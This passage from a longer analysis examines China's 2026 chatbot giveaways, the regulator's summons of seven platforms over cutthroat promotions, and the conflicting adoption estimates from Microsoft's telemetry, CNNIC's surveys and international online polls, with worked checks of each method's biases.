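The rush on 6 February caused outages at Qwen, and Alibaba briefly stopped issuing vouchers. *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* (Chen, 2026) quotes a company official as saying that Alibaba was "urgently adding resources". Alibaba then moved the end of the drinks offer from 12 to 17 February.

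The shops had no such quick fix, because Alibaba could subsidize demand across the country in a morning but couldn't add staff at the shops. The Wire China describes chaos for baristas and delivery drivers, and couriers queued outside a tea shop in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, to collect orders. Spread evenly over 300,000 shops, 10 million orders in nine hours would be only about 33 per shop, so the orders must have piled up at popular chains and in busy districts.

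WeChat also hindered the Qwen giveaway by blocking links to it, on the grounds that its rules forbid rewards for sharing content. Tencent owns WeChat and was promoting Yuanbao at the time. WeChat restricted Yuanbao's links too, after they had spread rapidly through group chats, which makes the block on Qwen look less like an attack on a rival. Yuanbao soon got round the restriction with passwords that people could share as text. Tencent still had an advantage, because its assistant was designed for WeChat users, while Alibaba depended on a competitor's messaging app to spread its offer.

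### The summons of 13 February

On 13 February, a week after Qwen's offer began, the State Administration for Market Regulation called in seven companies for talks: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Douyin, the online retailer JD.com, the delivery company Meituan and Taobao Instant Commerce. *Market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions, cutthroat competition* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the regulator told them to obey the laws on unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce. It also told them to standardize their promotions and eliminate involution, the self-defeating competition that the Central Committee had wanted officials to deal with.

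A voucher war fits that description well. If Alibaba gives away tea, Tencent may feel it has to give away more cash, and Baidu has to follow or lose users. Each can end up with about the same market share as before and less money for research. The companies would reply that a free trial is a normal way to introduce a new product, and that the payment giveaways of 2014 left China with a service people still use.

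Billman presents the talks as a response to the AI giveaways, prompted by fear that AI could become another industry with ruinous price competition. That is plausible, but it goes further than the published reports of the regulator's statement. Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies* (2026) summarizes the demands in general terms and mentions no AI product. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) says only that the talks may have been related to the AI red packets.

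The list of companies partly supports Billman, since it includes all four main campaigners (Douyin belongs to ByteDance). But JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Instant Commerce had spent much of the previous year in a price war over food delivery. The regulator had held talks about it in May and July 2025, and Global Neighbours' *Chinese Regulators Demand Tech Giants End ‘Instant Retail’ Subsidy War* reports that the concerns then included food waste and strain on couriers. Qwen's free tea promoted an AI app by paying for millions of fast deliveries, so it was part of both the AI contest and the delivery one, and the regulator could have objected to it without having any view on chatbots.

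The summons was part of a broader effort. The next day, the regulator published antitrust guidelines that cover below-cost pricing and exclusive deals, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). Beijing's city regulator summoned 12 platforms in March, and Caixin's *Beijing Summons E-Commerce Giants Over Excessive Competition* (2026) reported further talks in June, around a big shopping festival.

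The talks had little visible effect on the AI campaigns. ByteDance's prize draws went ahead at the gala three days later, Tencent's campaign ran to its planned end, and Baidu's continued into March. If the regulator had wanted to stop the giveaways, it would presumably have done so before the companies had spent so much of the money.

The State Council wanted AI in more products and services, and the market regulator wanted companies to stop buying customers at a loss. These goals are compatible if people adopt AI because they find it useful. In August, the planning agency had already attached a warning against disorderly competition to AI Plus.

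The summons is still evidence against the idea that the leadership ordered the giveaways, because a regulator would be unlikely to publicly reprimand companies for carrying out a national assignment. It isn't proof, since Chinese agencies sometimes pursue conflicting goals. But if the leadership had considered rapid growth in chatbot use urgent enough to justify the cost, it could have told the regulator to wait until after the holiday.

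## Microsoft's estimate from Windows computers

Chinese companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars in early 2026 to get people to try chatbots, but Microsoft's estimate of the country's adoption rate rose by only 0.1 percentage points. This was the smallest gain of any economy in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Ukraine and Syria each gained 0.4 points, and India, Turkey and Mongolia overtook China during the quarter.

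Microsoft's measure, AI User Share, could hardly have registered the giveaways, which took place mostly on phones. It is built from telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, and these records come mainly from Windows computers and tablets. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the giveaways were an enormous waste of money, even though it implies this at face value.

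### From Windows records to a national rate

Misra and colleagues, who work at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, summarize the measure as three numbers multiplied together: the share of Microsoft users who use AI, the share of the population with a desktop device, and a factor for mobile use. The full calculation has more steps. Here it is for an imaginary country, with invented inputs throughout:

1. Microsoft's records show who visited any of 19 AI tools, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Microsoft leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month and works out what share of the rest visited at least one tool. Say it's 16%.
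2. Many people refuse to share their usage records. Where fewer people share than the world average, Microsoft mixes in the world's AI rate. Here 30% of users share their records, against 60% worldwide, so the country's own rate gets a weight of 30/60, or one half. The world's rate, say 24%, gets the other half. The blended rate is 20%.
3. Microsoft counts the active Windows devices and divides by Windows' share of the computer and tablet market, which gives an estimate for devices of every kind. With 28 Windows devices per 100 working-age people and a market share of 80%, the country has 35 devices per 100 people.
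4. Microsoft turns this into a device factor. The country with the fewest devices gets 10%, and a country at the 90th percentile gets 100%. If those two have 5 and 95 devices per 100 people, a country with 35 is a third of the way up and gets 40%. Multiplying 20% by 40% gives a desktop share of 8%.
5. To add phones, Microsoft multiplies the desktop share by the ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic in the country. With a ratio of 1.2, the mobile share is 9.6%.
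6. Some people use AI on both, and Microsoft doesn't want to count them twice. It estimates the overlap by multiplying the two shares (8% of 9.6% is about 0.8%) and subtracts it. AI User Share is 8 + 9.6 - 0.8, or 16.8%.

The 90-minute threshold in the first step applies to all the activity that Microsoft can observe, not just time spent with chatbots, according to Our World in Data. Misra and colleagues use it to exclude people who barely use the computer or do most things on another device, because such people look like non-users of AI even if they aren't. Excluding them tends to raise the rate.

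The device factor scores how well equipped a country is with desktop devices compared with others, although the short formula calls it the share of the population with one. This is how 35 devices per 100 people became 40%. Misra and colleagues needed some such adjustment because some countries have more than one device per person. But it means that the 8% isn't a head count, and that a gap between two countries can come from a difference in how many computers they have.

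In a richer imaginary country, 20% of Windows users also visit chatbots, but the device factor is 90%, and the mobile ratio is 0.8 because people there rely less on phones. Its AI User Share is 29.8%, 13 percentage points above the first country's.

Some of that gap would be real, because people without a computer can't use a chatbot on one. The mobile ratio should add back those who use a phone instead, but only if people divide their chatbot use between phones and computers the same way they divide the rest of their internet use. Misra and colleagues say that the assumptions behind this step "are difficult to validate". Those assumptions are especially doubtful for China, where the companies have competed over phone apps. The step also has a large effect on the estimate. The mobile ratio would have to be about 4.7 instead of 1.2 to bring the first imaginary country up to 42.8%, CNNIC's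 figure for China.

Microsoft also limits the ratio to guard against outliers. If a country's ratio is more than 1.8 times its regional average, Microsoft uses the regional average instead. A country with a ratio of 2.4 in a region that averages 1.2 would get an estimate of 16.8% instead of 25.7%. The rule is sensible if 2.4 is a mistake, but it makes the estimate too low if people in that country really do everything on their phones.

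The overlap step has the opposite bias. Multiplying the two shares assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone, which seems unlikely, especially for people who use a chatbot all day at work. Misra and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the true overlap is probably larger, and say this could make the final figure slightly too high. The error may be more than slight. If half of the desktop users in the first country also use AI on their phones, the total falls from 16.8% to 13.6%, and if all of them do, it falls to 9.6%. Because this error affects every country, it distorts comparisons between countries less than it distorts the rates themselves.

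### Six quarters of figures

The table gives Microsoft's rates for China and four points of comparison.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15.4% | 16.3% | 16.4% | – |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

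The gap between China and the United States was 10.9 points in the first half of 2025, 12.0 points in the second half and 14.9 points in early 2026. A chapter of Microsoft's May report attributes a "growth wave in Asia" partly to better performance in Asian languages. The chapter discusses Japan at length but doesn't explain why China wasn't part of the wave, though Chinese is one of the 14 languages in the benchmark Microsoft cites.

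Microsoft published its figures for the second quarter on 21 September 2026. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (البيان) reported that the American rate rose to 33.0% in *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026). The figures for Japan and South Korea come from *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Neither article gives a rate for China, though Phoenix reports that use rose in nearly every economy. China would have needed to gain 1.7 points in one quarter, reaching 18.1%, to keep the gap with the United States from widening.

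The rates come without margins of error, so a difference of a tenth of a point may not be meaningful. A single visit is enough to count someone as a user, so *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), in the American advertising trade publication MediaPost, overstates the metric when it describes it as "how many people use AI daily".

### Why the same paper has China at 15.4% and at 20%

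Misra and colleagues' two figures for China differ mostly because they cover different periods. The 15.4% comes from their country table, which pools data since late 2024 to smooth out seasonal swings and short-term jumps. The 20% is a three-month rolling average, so it leaves out the months before DeepSeek became popular, when China's rate was about 8%.

The paper doesn't give the exact start date, but Microsoft's January 2026 report measures South Korea's growth from October 2024, so the records may well begin then. If they run from October 2024 to June 2025, with China at 8% for the first four months and 20% for the other five, the average is 14.7%. That is close enough to 15.4% for the two figures to be compatible. The choice of months makes little difference for the United States, where the rolling average stayed around 25% throughout and the table has 26.3%.

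If Microsoft counted everyone who visited a chatbot at any time in the nine months, the nine-month rate should be at least as high as the rate for any three months within it, because it would include everyone who visited in those three months. A lower rate for the longer period makes sense only if Microsoft averages the rates for shorter periods, probably months, since the 90-minute filter works by the month. In that case, AI User Share is close to a count of monthly users, and "the first half of 2025" is a loose label for an average that includes some of 2024.

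The second half of 2025 is harder to explain. Misra and colleagues wrote that China's growth appeared to be sustained and that DeepSeek was keeping its new users engaged. If so, the rate for July to December should have been about 20% or higher. Microsoft published 16.3%, which looks like a small rise from 15.4% but is well below the rolling average in the middle of the year. Perhaps visits to the listed chatbots fell as excitement over DeepSeek faded, or Microsoft may have calculated the rolling average differently from the table. The January report doesn't mention the 20%, so Microsoft's own publications don't show which explanation is right. A fall in visits seems more likely, because the list of AI tools made China's rate depend heavily on DeepSeek.

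### The chatbots that Microsoft doesn't track

Microsoft's list of 19 tools leaves out Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, as well as Doubao and Yuanbao. There's no sign that Microsoft has added any of the three since Misra and colleagues published the list. Our World in Data listed the same 19 tools in spring 2026, and Microsoft's report in May still cited the 2025 paper for its method.

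The list is nearly complete for the United States. It includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok, Meta's assistant and Perplexity, and an American who uses none of these probably doesn't use a chatbot at all. Most of these tools are of little use in China. Microsoft reports that DeepSeek did well in China and some other countries because American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited there. China's rate therefore depends on DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen, but mostly on DeepSeek. Microsoft's January report put DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89%. This can't be its share of the whole market, because Doubao was China's most popular chatbot, but it makes sense as DeepSeek's share of the tools that Microsoft could see.

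The omission affects the estimate less than one might expect because people try several chatbots. A student in Wuhan who uses Doubao every day and opens DeepSeek on a laptop once a month still counts as a user. The records miss only people who never use any of the listed tools on a computer.

Microsoft's estimate probably misses many chatbot users. Its 16.3% is about 160 million people nationwide, slightly fewer than the 170 million monthly users that Doubao alone had in late 2025. For Microsoft's figure to be right, nearly every chatbot user in China, including DeepSeek's users, would have to use Doubao. Some of the 170 million will be second accounts, children or pensioners, so both numbers could be accurate, but that is unlikely.

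By 2026 the figures were much further apart. A news item listed under *微软七成AI业务营收依托OpenAI合作，收入结构牵动行业估值* (2026), on the Chinese news site 中华网, reports a ranking by the research firm QuestMobile that puts Doubao above 380 million monthly users in the first half of the year. Microsoft's 16.4% for January to March is still about 160 million people. Even if half of Doubao's users were duplicates or outside the age range, the remaining 190 million would exceed Microsoft's total for all chatbots in the country.

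So the 16.3% is almost certainly too low, and the American figure has no comparable omission, but the missing users may not account for the whole gap between the two countries. To match the American 28.3% in late 2025, China would have needed another 12 points, or about 117 million users whom Microsoft had missed. If they all came from Doubao, Microsoft would have to have missed about two thirds of the app's users at the time. That is conceivable because people use Doubao mainly on their phones, and the share would be smaller if Microsoft also missed users of Yuanbao and Kimi. But 117 million is a lot of people to assume, and there is no way to confirm from Microsoft's records that they exist.

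### Why the giveaways left no trace

Someone in Zhengzhou who updated the Qwen app on 6 February and used it to order a milk tea would count in Microsoft's estimate only after visiting Qwen or another listed tool on a computer. Qwen is on Microsoft's list, but the order took place on a phone, so no Windows computer recorded it. The mobile ratio wouldn't reflect the order either, because Microsoft calculates it from general internet traffic, and a few chats about tea don't change the mobile share of the country's traffic. AI User Share could therefore have stayed the same despite the millions of drink orders.

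ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao aren't on the list, so their campaigns could have lowered Microsoft's figure. An office worker who used DeepSeek on a work computer, then switched to Yuanbao after winning a red packet there, would have gone from user to non-user in the records.

If millions of people had liked the apps enough to start using chatbots on computers as well, some would have tried DeepSeek or Qwen, and the rate should have risen by more than 0.1 points. Japan's rose by 3.4 points in the same quarter. Use of DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen on Chinese computers had most likely levelled off by early 2026, whatever was happening on phones.

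Even that assumes that Microsoft gets data from enough of China's computers. Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and "partly China", so estimates for these places may be incomplete. They don't explain what "partly" means. The records might come from too few computers, or from an unrepresentative selection. If foreign companies' offices were over-represented, for example, the figure could be too high or too low depending on which chatbots those offices allow.

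China and the world both stood at 16.3% in late 2025, probably by chance rather than because Microsoft blended China's rate with the world average. Microsoft does the blending in the second step, before it adjusts for devices and phones, so even a country whose rate consisted entirely of the world's could end up far above or below the average. In early 2026, the world's figure also rose by 1.5 points while China's stayed the same. If China's rate were mostly the world average, it should have risen too, unless China's device factor or mobile ratio fell at the same time. Outsiders can't check how much blending Microsoft did, because it doesn't publish the share of Chinese users who send it data.

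Limited telemetry could also affect the device count, because Microsoft estimates how many computers a country has from the number of active Windows devices in its own records. If many Chinese computers send Microsoft no data, the count will be too low, and so will the device factor and everything Microsoft multiplies by it.

### Microsoft's defence and the uses of the measure

Microsoft has been fairly open about the metric's weaknesses. It says in its reports that it will add other indicators as they mature, though it calls the metric "the strongest cross-country measure available today". Misra and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards desktop computers and people who use Microsoft's products. They suggest adding data from companies that track phone apps, such as Sensor Tower, or web traffic, such as SimilarWeb.

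The best argument Microsoft's researchers give for their estimate is that the alternatives are worse. They write that comparable surveys are scarce outside the United States and that most international studies cover companies instead of people. World Bank researchers ranked countries by visits to ChatGPT per internet user. Brunei, Suriname, and St. Kitts and Nevis came out on top, probably because a few heavy users can distort the figures for a small country. Counting people instead of visits avoids this, because someone who opens ChatGPT 500 times still counts once.

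The checks that Misra and colleagues ran on their results do little to test their estimate for China. They found that their five leading countries all rank in the top 20 of several other AI indices, but agreement about Norway and Singapore wouldn't reveal a mistake about China. One of those indices also measures how ready governments are for AI rather than how much people use it. They also compared their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT", which can't show much about a country where most people use a different search engine and different chatbots.

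The search comparison illustrates how much the scaling matters. Misra and colleagues cite Sri Lanka's exceptionally high search interest as support for their finding that Microsoft users in many developing countries are keen on AI. Yet Sri Lanka is near the bottom of Microsoft's table, at 6.2% for the first half of 2025. Both can be true if the few people with computers use AI eagerly and the device factor then lowers the country's estimate.

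The measure works best for tracking computer use in one country over time. Misra and colleagues point out that the adjustment for phones doesn't change the underlying desktop trends, so a jump in desktop use will still show up if the mobile ratio is wrong by the same proportion every month. The records also showed the surge in China after DeepSeek's release many months before an annual survey would have, and they don't depend on people remembering what they used or knowing that it was AI.

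For China, AI User Share is therefore a reasonable guide to how many people open DeepSeek, and to a lesser extent Ernie or Qwen, on a Windows computer. This is useful because the State Council wants AI in offices and laboratories, where people still do much of their work on computers. Flat usage there might worry an official more than a temporary drop in orders for free tea. Microsoft could make the measure more informative by adding Doubao to its list, though it would still miss everyone who opens Doubao only on a phone.

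## China's official count of users

CNNIC telephones people and asks what they have used, so its count can include someone who opens Doubao only on a phone. Microsoft's estimate, which is based on Windows computers, would not include that person. CNNIC's four most recent totals are below.

| Date | Generative AI users | Share of the whole population | Share of internet users |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 249 million | 17.7% | 22.5% |
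| June 2025 | 515 million | 36.5% | 45.9% |
| December 2025 | 602 million | 42.8% | 53.5% |
| June 2026 | over 700 million | over 50% | – |

The last column divides each total by CNNIC's number of internet users on the same date. If that number was still 1.125 billion in June 2026, at least 62% of internet users were using generative AI by then.

CNNIC's percentages are shares of the entire mainland Chinese population, including young children. Dividing 602 million by 0.428 gives about 1.41 billion people, which fits the 1.125 billion people CNNIC counts as online plus the 279 million it counts as offline.

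The December totals come from CNNIC's 55th and 57th half-yearly statistical reports, *第 55 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025) and *第 57 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026). The 56th report, *第 56 次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2025), describes the users of June 2025 but gives no total in its chapter on generative AI. CNNIC released the June total that October at an industry conference, in a separate report covered in Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025).

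CNNIC announced the June 2026 total at the same annual conference, again in a separate report on generative AI, but this figure is less certain. *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026) introduces it with 据测算 ("by estimate"), which Xinhua left out of its English version. Neither article explains how CNNIC made the estimate, whereas CNNIC attributes the June 2025 share to its regular survey.

Some of the data in the September report may also be old. According to Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026), 76% of users ask AI questions, 48% use it for images or videos and 38% for text. All three figures match the December 2025 survey after rounding. But the share who use it for work summaries, minutes or presentations rose from 32.5% to 36%, so at least some of the data was probably new.

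### How CNNIC counts a user

The survey covers mainland residents aged six or over who have a mobile phone, or a landline at home or in a dormitory. CNNIC samples each of the 31 provincial-level regions separately and divides a region's interviews among its cities by population. For each city, it adds random four-digit endings to all the mobile prefixes, then shuffles the numbers and dials them. It uses a similar method for residential landlines. Interviewers use a computerized questionnaire, and CNNIC weights the results to match official population statistics.

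CNNIC doesn't state how many people it interviewed, but the survey was clearly large. CNNIC mentions in a footnote that the sample included more than 10,000 company employees. It also gives a maximum margin of error of 0.64 percentage points for shares such as internet penetration. A simple random sample would need about 23,000 people to guarantee that margin.

Applied to the whole population, the 0.64-point margin of error is about 9 million people, far less than the difference of more than 400 million between CNNIC's and Microsoft's figures. But the margin covers only random sampling error, not errors caused by people who refuse the survey call or misremember what they have used. CNNIC doesn't publish its response rate or the wording of its questions.

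CNNIC defines the 42.8% as the share of the population that used a generative AI product or service in the past six months, so someone who asked DeepSeek a single question in August would count in December. Because this definition counts one-time and daily users alike, a total based on it can't show a shift from trial use to everyday application. CNNIC's director, Liu Yulin, said the June 2025 total did show such a shift, according to Newsgd.

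The official count also includes people who use AI embedded in other products. Among users in December 2025, 41.4% had used an assistant built into a phone or other mobile device, and 22.8% had used a plug-in inside another app. These features probably didn't inflate the total much, because 86.0% of users, or about 518 million people (37% of the population), said they had used a generative AI app. However, some respondents might think of Baidu's search app as an AI app.

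Many of these people don't use AI much. According to QuestMobile data cited by CNNIC, the average user spent 143 minutes a month in the AI companies' own apps, or less than five minutes a day. The average was about 35 minutes a month for AI plug-ins and less than six for phone makers' assistants.

### Who the users are

Young people make up a large share of generative AI users, and use has spread quickly to older people. For December 2024, CNNIC published the share of internet users in each age group who used generative AI. For December 2025, it published only the age breakdown of generative AI users, but combining that with the age breakdown of all internet users gives comparable rates.

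| Age | Share of all AI users, December 2025 | Internet users of that age who used AI, December 2024 | Internet users of that age who used AI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and under | 26.4% | 21.1% | 78% |
| 20–29 | 21.3% | 41.5% | 89% |
| 30–39 | 22.0% | 23.9% | 64% |
| 40–49 | 15.1% | 19.1% | 50% |
| 50–59 | 10.1% | 10.7% | 28% |
| 60 and over | 5.1% | – | 18% |

People with at least a junior college education were 38.6% of users in December 2025. Many of the rest were still at school, since students of all kinds made up 30.1% of users. Factory workers were 1.3% and farm workers 2.3%. A year earlier, 47.0% of internet users with a college education used generative AI, compared with 12.6% of those without one.

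Asking questions is by far the most common use, but making or editing images and videos grew fastest, from 33.0% of users in June 2025 to 47.8% in December. About 30% used AI for entertainment, and 10.8% used it to write or edit code.

The age figures are not all consistent. The published rates for people under 60 in December 2024 account for about 210 million users. To reach the total of 249 million, another 39 million users would have to be 60 or over, which would be a quarter of internet users that age and more than twice the rate for people in their fifties. Yet CNNIC's figures for June 2025 imply only about 22 million users aged 60 or over, even though the national total had doubled by then. The 249 million may therefore be too high, or the rates for some age groups too low.

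The figures for under-20s are even odder. CNNIC's data imply about 39 million users in this group in December 2024, 174 million in June 2025 and 159 million that December. On these numbers, children and teenagers supplied half of the country's growth in the first half of 2025, and then millions of them stopped while every other age group kept growing. The June figure would be well over four fifths of everyone under 20 who was online, including six-year-olds. It is hard to believe that use spread that far in half a year, though a surge after DeepSeek's release is plausible, since a chatbot that does homework will spread fast in a school.

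### 80% or 90% of the population online

The Wire China's statement that over 90% of the population uses the internet is probably based on "Individuals Using the Internet", an indicator of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. CNNIC reports a value of 91.8% for this indicator for December 2025, in a table at the back of the same report that gives 80.1% at the front. The two figures, which looked like a disagreement between sources, could therefore both come from CNNIC.

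CNNIC explains the higher figure only in general terms. It says it worked the figure out with regard to how other countries usually report the indicator and how individuals in China use the internet. Many countries survey a limited age range, such as 16 to 74, and CNNIC's other numbers suggest that an age limit could explain most of the difference:

- Of everyone in mainland China, 80.1% are online.
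- Without the roughly 63 million children under six, the share is about 84%.
- Without people aged 60 or over as well, it is about 90.5%.

CNNIC doesn't confirm that it used an age limit. There may also be other differences in the calculation, since the domestic rate rose from 78.6% to 80.1% during 2025 while the international rate fell from 92.0% to 91.8%.

The 80.1% is the right figure to compare with the 42.8%, because both are shares of the whole population. Applying the 91.8% to the whole population would give about 1.29 billion internet users and imply that 47% of them used generative AI, instead of 53.5%.

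### How far to trust the count

CNNIC has some reason to want a high number. The foreword to its February 2026 report lists the spread of AI through the economy among the achievements at the close of the 2021–2025 plan. On 4 March, the day before the government submitted its new plan to the legislature, People's Daily Online's *China's generative AI users top 600 mln* (2026) reported the 602 million figure alongside praise for the party leadership's attention to AI. A fall in the number would have been awkward to publish that week. But the State Council's 70% goal is for devices and agents, so CNNIC had no user target to meet.

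CNNIC does publish unwelcome numbers. It reported that the number of people shopping online fell from 974 million to 937 million during 2025, although the government was trying hard to raise consumption. It also reported that search engines lost 96 million users that year. If CNNIC invented statistics to please its superiors, it would presumably have hidden the fall in online shopping.

Instability in the counts is a more serious problem than bias. CNNIC's count of people who read novels online rose by 59 million in the second half of 2024, then fell by 62 million in the next six months. Online reading is long established in China, so it's unlikely that so many people took it up and dropped it within a year. Swings this large are several times the stated margin of error, so some of them probably come from changes in who answered the survey or how they understood the questions.

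Whether respondents understand the question matters especially for AI. CNNIC estimated from its surveys that 331 million people had heard of generative AI products in December 2024, and that 515 million had used one six months later. If both surveys were right, at least 184 million people went from not having heard of the technology to using it within half a year. DeepSeek was widely covered in the news during those months, so many of them must have been new users. But others may have already been using an AI feature on their phones and only then learned what it was called. They would exaggerate the growth in users but not the later total.

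Outsiders can't check the count directly, because CNNIC doesn't publish the individual answers. The National Data Administration's figure of about 250 million for the end of 2024 is probably CNNIC's 249 million rounded, so it doesn't help. As a rough check against app data, the 518 million people who said they had used an AI app in the second half of 2025 were about three times Doubao's monthly users late that year. The count could still be right, because people also used DeepSeek and other apps and many would open one less than once a month, but there would have to be a great many occasional users.

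Microsoft's estimate works out at about 160 million users. For CNNIC's count to agree with it, nearly three quarters of the people counted would have to be mistaken, untruthful, or outside the age range Microsoft covers. Some surely are, but the count is still probably a fair guide, to within some tens of millions, to how many people in China have recently tried generative AI, and a poor guide to how many use it regularly.

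### The rise during the giveaways

The number of users rose by about 100 million in the first half of 2026. It had risen by 87 million in the previous six months, which had no Spring Festival, and by 266 million in the six months before that, when DeepSeek's model came out. The half-year of the giveaways therefore added only slightly more users than the one before it, and far fewer than the one in which DeepSeek's free chatbot became famous.

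The campaigns may have added more than the extra 13 million or so users, because growth had slowed sharply during 2025 and might have kept slowing without them. They may also have added fewer, since growth might have sped up anyway as the models improved and phone makers built AI into more devices. The June 2026 total is also a rounded estimate, so a difference of 13 million is too small to mean much.

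Many of the people who took part were not new to AI. About 140 million people had made a first purchase through Qwen by the end of February, which is more than the national increase in AI users up to June. Unless tens of millions of other people stopped using AI in the same months, at least 40 million of Qwen's customers must already have been AI users. For example, a student who had been using Doubao since 2024 and ordered a free tea through Qwen would be a new customer for Alibaba but would not increase CNNIC's total.

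The six-month definition also helps the campaigns look successful. A pensioner who used Qwen only once, on 6 February, still counted as a user at the end of June. The December 2026 total will be the first to leave out people who tried AI for the holiday and never went back. CNNIC will publish it early in 2027 if it keeps to its usual schedule.

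## Surveys that put the same questions to people in several countries

Unlike CNNIC's count, surveys that put the same question to people in China and the United States can, at least in principle, show which country uses AI more. In the two most recent such surveys with results on use, China is well ahead.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Among Chinese respondents, 89% said they intentionally used AI tools at least every few months, compared with 53% of Americans. In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a five-country survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 60% of Chinese employees and 37% of American employees reported using AI in their jobs at least weekly.

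| Survey | Dates | People per country | Question | Who counts as a user | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to mid-January 2025 | 1,001 to 1,098 | "how often do you intentionally use AI tools, including generative AI tools?" (in personal life, work or studies) | Adults who answered "every few months" or more often | 89% | 53% |
| Edelman | 17 to 27 October 2025 | 1,000 | "How often are you using artificial intelligence" in your job? (with machine learning, language processing and generative AI as examples) | Employees who answered weekly or more often | 60% | 37% |

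Edelman gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points for each country. The margin is wider for employees alone, but gaps of 23 and 36 points are too large to be due to chance.

Other international surveys add little evidence about AI use. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries for its annual AI Monitor in March and April 2025. The questions compiled in Stanford University's yearly review, the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), are about people's opinions of AI, not how often they use it. The review's chart of AI use at work comes from Gillespie and colleagues, so it isn't independent support for their result. Ipsos (2026) also surveyed 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025, but China wasn't one of them.

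The case for a Chinese lead therefore depends on two surveys, and in both of them the Chinese figure looks too high.

### Comparing the answers with other counts

Gillespie and colleagues' figure of 53% for the United States is believable. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that 46.3% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in the last quarter of 2024, based on the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey they run. Gillespie and colleagues asked a slightly broader question, so 53% is about what one would expect.

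The 89% figure for China is much harder to believe. CNNIC found that 22.5% of internet users had adopted the technology by December 2024, about a quarter of that. Even among internet users in their twenties, the rate was only 41.5%. Gillespie and colleagues also finished their fieldwork in mid-January 2025, before DeepSeek's new model made chatbots widely known across China.

Part of the explanation may be that people counted AI tools other than chatbots. Gillespie and colleagues told respondents to leave out AI that works behind the scenes, such as email filters, but someone who asks a phone's voice assistant for the weather is intentionally using an AI tool. Their figures for employees suggest that this matters a lot. In late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, 89% of Chinese employees already reported using AI at work, compared with 37% of American employees. The Chinese employees can't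 have been thinking mainly of chatbots. Two years later, after chatbots had spread, the figures were 93% and 66%, so China's lead had shrunk from 52 points to 27.

Edelman's figures have the same problem. Pew Research Center's national survey *Americans and AI* (2026) found that 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, which is close to Edelman's 37% for American employees. But for China, CNNIC's age figures imply that about 55% of internet users aged 20 to 59 used generative AI for any purpose in the second half of 2025, so it's hard to see how 60% of employees could have been using it every week for work. Some presumably meant other kinds of AI, since Edelman's question also named machine learning, but the sample probably contained too many keen users as well.

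### Who answers online surveys in China

Both surveys ran online, and the Chinese people who answer online surveys are not typical of the country. Gillespie and colleagues' Chinese sample was more urban than the population, and 76% had a university degree. Only 10% were 65 or over, although the researchers had aimed for 17%.

Edelman set quotas for age, gender and region in China but not for education. It warns that online samples in countries with less internet access tend to be younger, more urban and more affluent. This may apply to China, because by CNNIC's domestic measure a fifth of the population is offline and can't answer an online survey. By Edelman's own table the skew should hardly matter there, since it lists China as 92% online, one point below the United States.

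The education skew alone could raise a national figure from 22.5% to 38.7%, based on CNNIC's rates for December 2024. Those rates were 47.0% for internet users with a college education and 12.6% for the rest. For the two to average 22.5%, about 29% of internet users must have had a college education. If graduates made up 76% of the sample, as they did in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, the same rates would average 38.7% (76% of 47.0 plus 24% of 12.6).

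| People included | Share with a college education | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with people offline counted as non-users | – | 17.7% |
| All internet users | 29% | 22.5% |
| Internet users in the mix of the online sample | 76% | 38.7% |

So an online survey that used CNNIC's question could report 39% for a country where the rate was 18%, even if everyone answered honestly. The overstatement could be slightly larger, because CNNIC counts junior colleges as college and some of their graduates may be recorded in the online sample as having vocational qualifications.

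If the same skew inflated Edelman's Chinese figure by the same proportion (38.7 to 22.5), the 60% would fall to about 35%, just below the American 37%. This correction is probably too large, because AI spread quickly during 2025 to people without degrees, so the sample's mix of education levels matters less. Edelman doesn't report its respondents' education.

Gillespie and colleagues knew about the skew and repeated their comparisons with controls for age and education. The differences between countries remained. A harsh reweighting partly supports them. If every graduate in their Chinese sample used AI, 54% of the others must have used it for the total to reach 89%. Reducing graduates to 29% of internet users lowers the rate to 67%, and counting everyone offline as a non-user lowers it to 54%, still about level with the American 53%.

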